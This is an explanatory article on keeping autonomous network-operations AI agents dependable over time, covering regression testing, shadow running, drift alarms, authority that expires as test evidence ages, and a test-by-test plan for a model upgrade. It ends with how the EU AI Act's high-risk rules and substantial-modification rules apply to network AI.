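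Operators who run open models themselves don't have to worry about a provider withdrawing the model, but they still have to replace worn-out hardware. Parra-Ullauri and colleagues measure how models perform on different hardware because it can affect accuracy as well as speed. Pinning is still worthwhile as long as the operator also schedules upgrades, because it gives engineers time to test an upgrade and an earlier version to go back to.

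### Keeping the evidence up to date

Parra-Ullauri and colleagues describe a system for managing network AI from training to retirement. One part keeps a catalogue of model versions, deploys them, raises alerts about anomalies and retires old ones. Probes across the network measure the running models' accuracy, delay and use of computing resources. Engineers try models on a digital twin before and after deployment. The paper demonstrates the system with a model that classifies application traffic, so it lists useful parts but gives little evidence of how well they would work for an agent. An agent's entry in such a catalogue would need to include its instructions, tools, permissions and latest test results as well as the model version.

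Regression tests are tasks that the agent used to pass and should still pass after a change. They should include tasks that cover every serious mistake the agent has made on the live network. Because a fixed set may leak or become too easy, the operator should add newly generated tasks each time.

The number of tasks needed depends on what the operator has to show. The upper limit for the failure rate, calculated with the same formula as for the policy gate, falls to 1% after about 380 independent tasks without a failure. At five minutes each, these tasks take about 32 hours on one emulator or less than two hours on 20. Machine time is therefore not a good reason to skip them, though people need much longer to prepare realistic tasks and review the failures.

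In shadow running, a new version receives the same live data as the current one and proposes actions but can't carry them out. Engineers then compare the two versions' choices. On a network with about 200 difficult incidents a week, two weeks would give about 400 comparisons. If the versions disagreed on 5%, engineers would have about 20 cases to judge. If they reviewed only those, they would miss any mistake that both versions made, so they should also review some cases in which the versions agree.

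Shadow running also has a harder limit, which is that the new version's proposals are never carried out. If the new version proposes isolating a router and the current one restarts a port, the network reacts only to the restart. Nobody learns whether isolating the router would have worked, and the new version's later proposals respond to a situation it would not have created.

A drift alarm compares recent data or results with an earlier period. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions normally fail. In 200 actions, engineers should expect about four failures and would very rarely see ten or more, so an alarm set at ten would rarely be false. But if the true rate rose to 5%, the alarm would have only about a 50% chance of going off in the first 200 actions. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but produce more false alarms. The alarm also counts only failures that somebody notices, so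 the operator should monitor the inputs too. A sudden change in traffic or in the wording of tickets may come before the first failure.

The operator can also reduce an agent's authority as its evidence gets older. Ericsson recommends restricting both the scope and the duration of agents' powers. One possible policy is:

| Evidence about the agent | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Passed all tests in the past 30 days, no important change since | Isolate one router at a time |
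| Tests are 30 to 90 days old, or a drift alarm has gone off | Propose changes for approval |
| Tests are more than 90 days old, or the model is new and untested | Read and diagnose |

The periods are only examples. The important part is that authority falls automatically unless a new test renews it, so if a busy team forgets to retest, the agent loses authority. But a permission could expire during a major outage, when engineers need the agent most. An operator can mostly avoid this by renewing permissions well before the deadline and letting an agent finish or undo a change before its authority drops. Engineers also need to be able to work without the agent.

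### A model upgrade, test by test

Suppose an operator lets an agent isolate one router at a time without approval. The model's provider will withdraw the current version in 60 days, and the operator plans to move to the next version and change nothing else.

| Test | Repeat it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding requests, including ones it should send back | Yes, in full | The new model may interpret the same words differently |
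| Repairs, with a safety check after every action | Yes, partly with new tasks | It may reach the same result by a riskier route |
| Repeated runs of the same task | Yes | Consistency can fall while average success rises |
| Prompt injections and false remedies | Yes, with new attacks | Resistance differs between models |
| Confidence scores | Yes | A score of 95% may no longer mean the same thing |
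| Work alongside other agents | Yes | Other agents will receive different messages and actions |
| Speed and cost | Yes | A slower answer may miss its deadline |
| Policy gate | Briefly | The code is the same, but the model may format its requests differently |
| Account permissions | Briefly | They should be the same, and a mistake would be serious |
| Rollback | Briefly | The method is the same, but the new model may make changes in a different order |
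| Engineers' review of its proposals | Yes, once it is in use | A more persuasive style may hide errors |

The brief tests are another reason to put limits in ordinary code, since a warning in the prompt needs a full retest with every version.

The operator should compare the two versions task by task as well as on average. Suppose the old version passes 360 of 400 repair tasks and the new one passes 372. Suppose also that the new version passes 20 tasks that the old one failed, but fails 8 that the old one passed. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably better overall.

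The operator still needs to read the eight new failures. If six of them involve isolating a core router while its neighbour is already down, the upgrade has made the agent worse at one of its most dangerous jobs. The operator could upgrade anyway and require approval in that situation. After two weeks of shadow running, it could give the new version authority over a few of the less important routers and keep the old version ready until the withdrawal date.

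### When network AI counts as high-risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines of May 2026, lists three conditions that AI in critical digital infrastructure has to meet to count as high-risk:

- Its intended use is as a safety component.
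- That use is part of managing and operating the infrastructure.
- The authorities have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

The draft guidelines interpret "safety component" narrowly, as a system that directly protects the infrastructure against risks of physical harm or property damage. In the European Commission's draft examples, AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk, but AI that manages trouble tickets, predicts network load or optimises the network for customers has no direct safety function. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, similarly explains that systems used solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not fulfil a safety function.

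A fault finder like BiAn or a capacity agent like RAN Guardian would therefore probably not be high-risk. This is surprising after the Rogers outage, which cut off emergency calls. The amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu also covers a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A lawyer could argue that an agent able to take down a mobile core fits this definition whatever its purpose. The draft guidelines make this argument difficult. Jones Day notes in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) that they are not binding, but it expects authorities to use them as a benchmark.

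Giving an agent more authority could also weaken an operator's case that it isn't high-risk. One of the Commission's electricity examples is a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage. The Commission doesn't consider this system high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself and a false warning causes no outage. Neither reason applies to an agent that reroutes traffic.

### When an upgrade becomes a new system

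The Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a "substantial modification" is a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in this assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples and treats the modified system as a new one that needs its own assessment. Changes in a system that keeps learning after release don't count if the provider planned and assessed them beforehand.

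*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies these rules to a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool's vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which greatly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such updates. Providers therefore have a strategic choice about how broadly to write that assessment. The provider of a high-risk network agent might specify one model version or allow any later version that passes a stated set of tests. The second option makes upgrades easier but protects the network only if the tests are good and stay up to date.

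Schnurr's hospital example is even closer to a network with several agents. One system estimates the risk of surgery as a score, and another uses that score to set how sensitive its alarms are after the operation. An update makes the first system more accurate but changes the range of its scores. The alarms may get worse, although nobody has changed the alarm system and neither system on its own has undergone a substantial modification.

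The legal trigger also doesn't cover some of the changes that make a test result outdated. It applies to changes in the AI system or its purpose, not to busier cells or new kinds of attack. Providers' separate duty to monitor high-risk systems after release is better suited to those changes.

Responsibility can also move, because a company that modifies a system may legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Schnurr thinks the rules suit agents poorly, because an agent with a broad set of tools may start doing high-risk work that nobody explicitly assigned to it. The paper's series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how regulators settle this, but Schnurr is solely responsible for the paper's conclusions.

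### Dates, records and standards

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the category that includes critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. McCann FitzGerald says that systems in use before the 2027 date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. It also gives a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. The exemption gives some operators a legal reason to keep an old model even when a newer one would be safer.

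The Act will also require high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep those logs for at least six months. Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* summarises one company founder's view that the amendment postponed these duties without changing their substance. Six months is fairly short for studying drift, because comparing this Christmas's traffic and agent decisions with last year's requires logs that go back at least a year.

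A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, but these standards are late. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Belter and Głąbowski describe two telecom frameworks from the European standards body ETSI, one for highly automated network management and one for AI that applies policies according to context. According to a survey of the first that they cite, a main barrier to full autonomy is the lack of assurance across different parts of the network. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, covers an AI system's whole life through four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Belter and Głąbowski consider such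 frameworks valuable but mostly focused on individual models and applications. They point out that a network controller's actions also change the conditions for its next decision.

3GPP's scale of network autonomy is no substitute, since an agent could keep its level after an upgrade that made its repairs worse.
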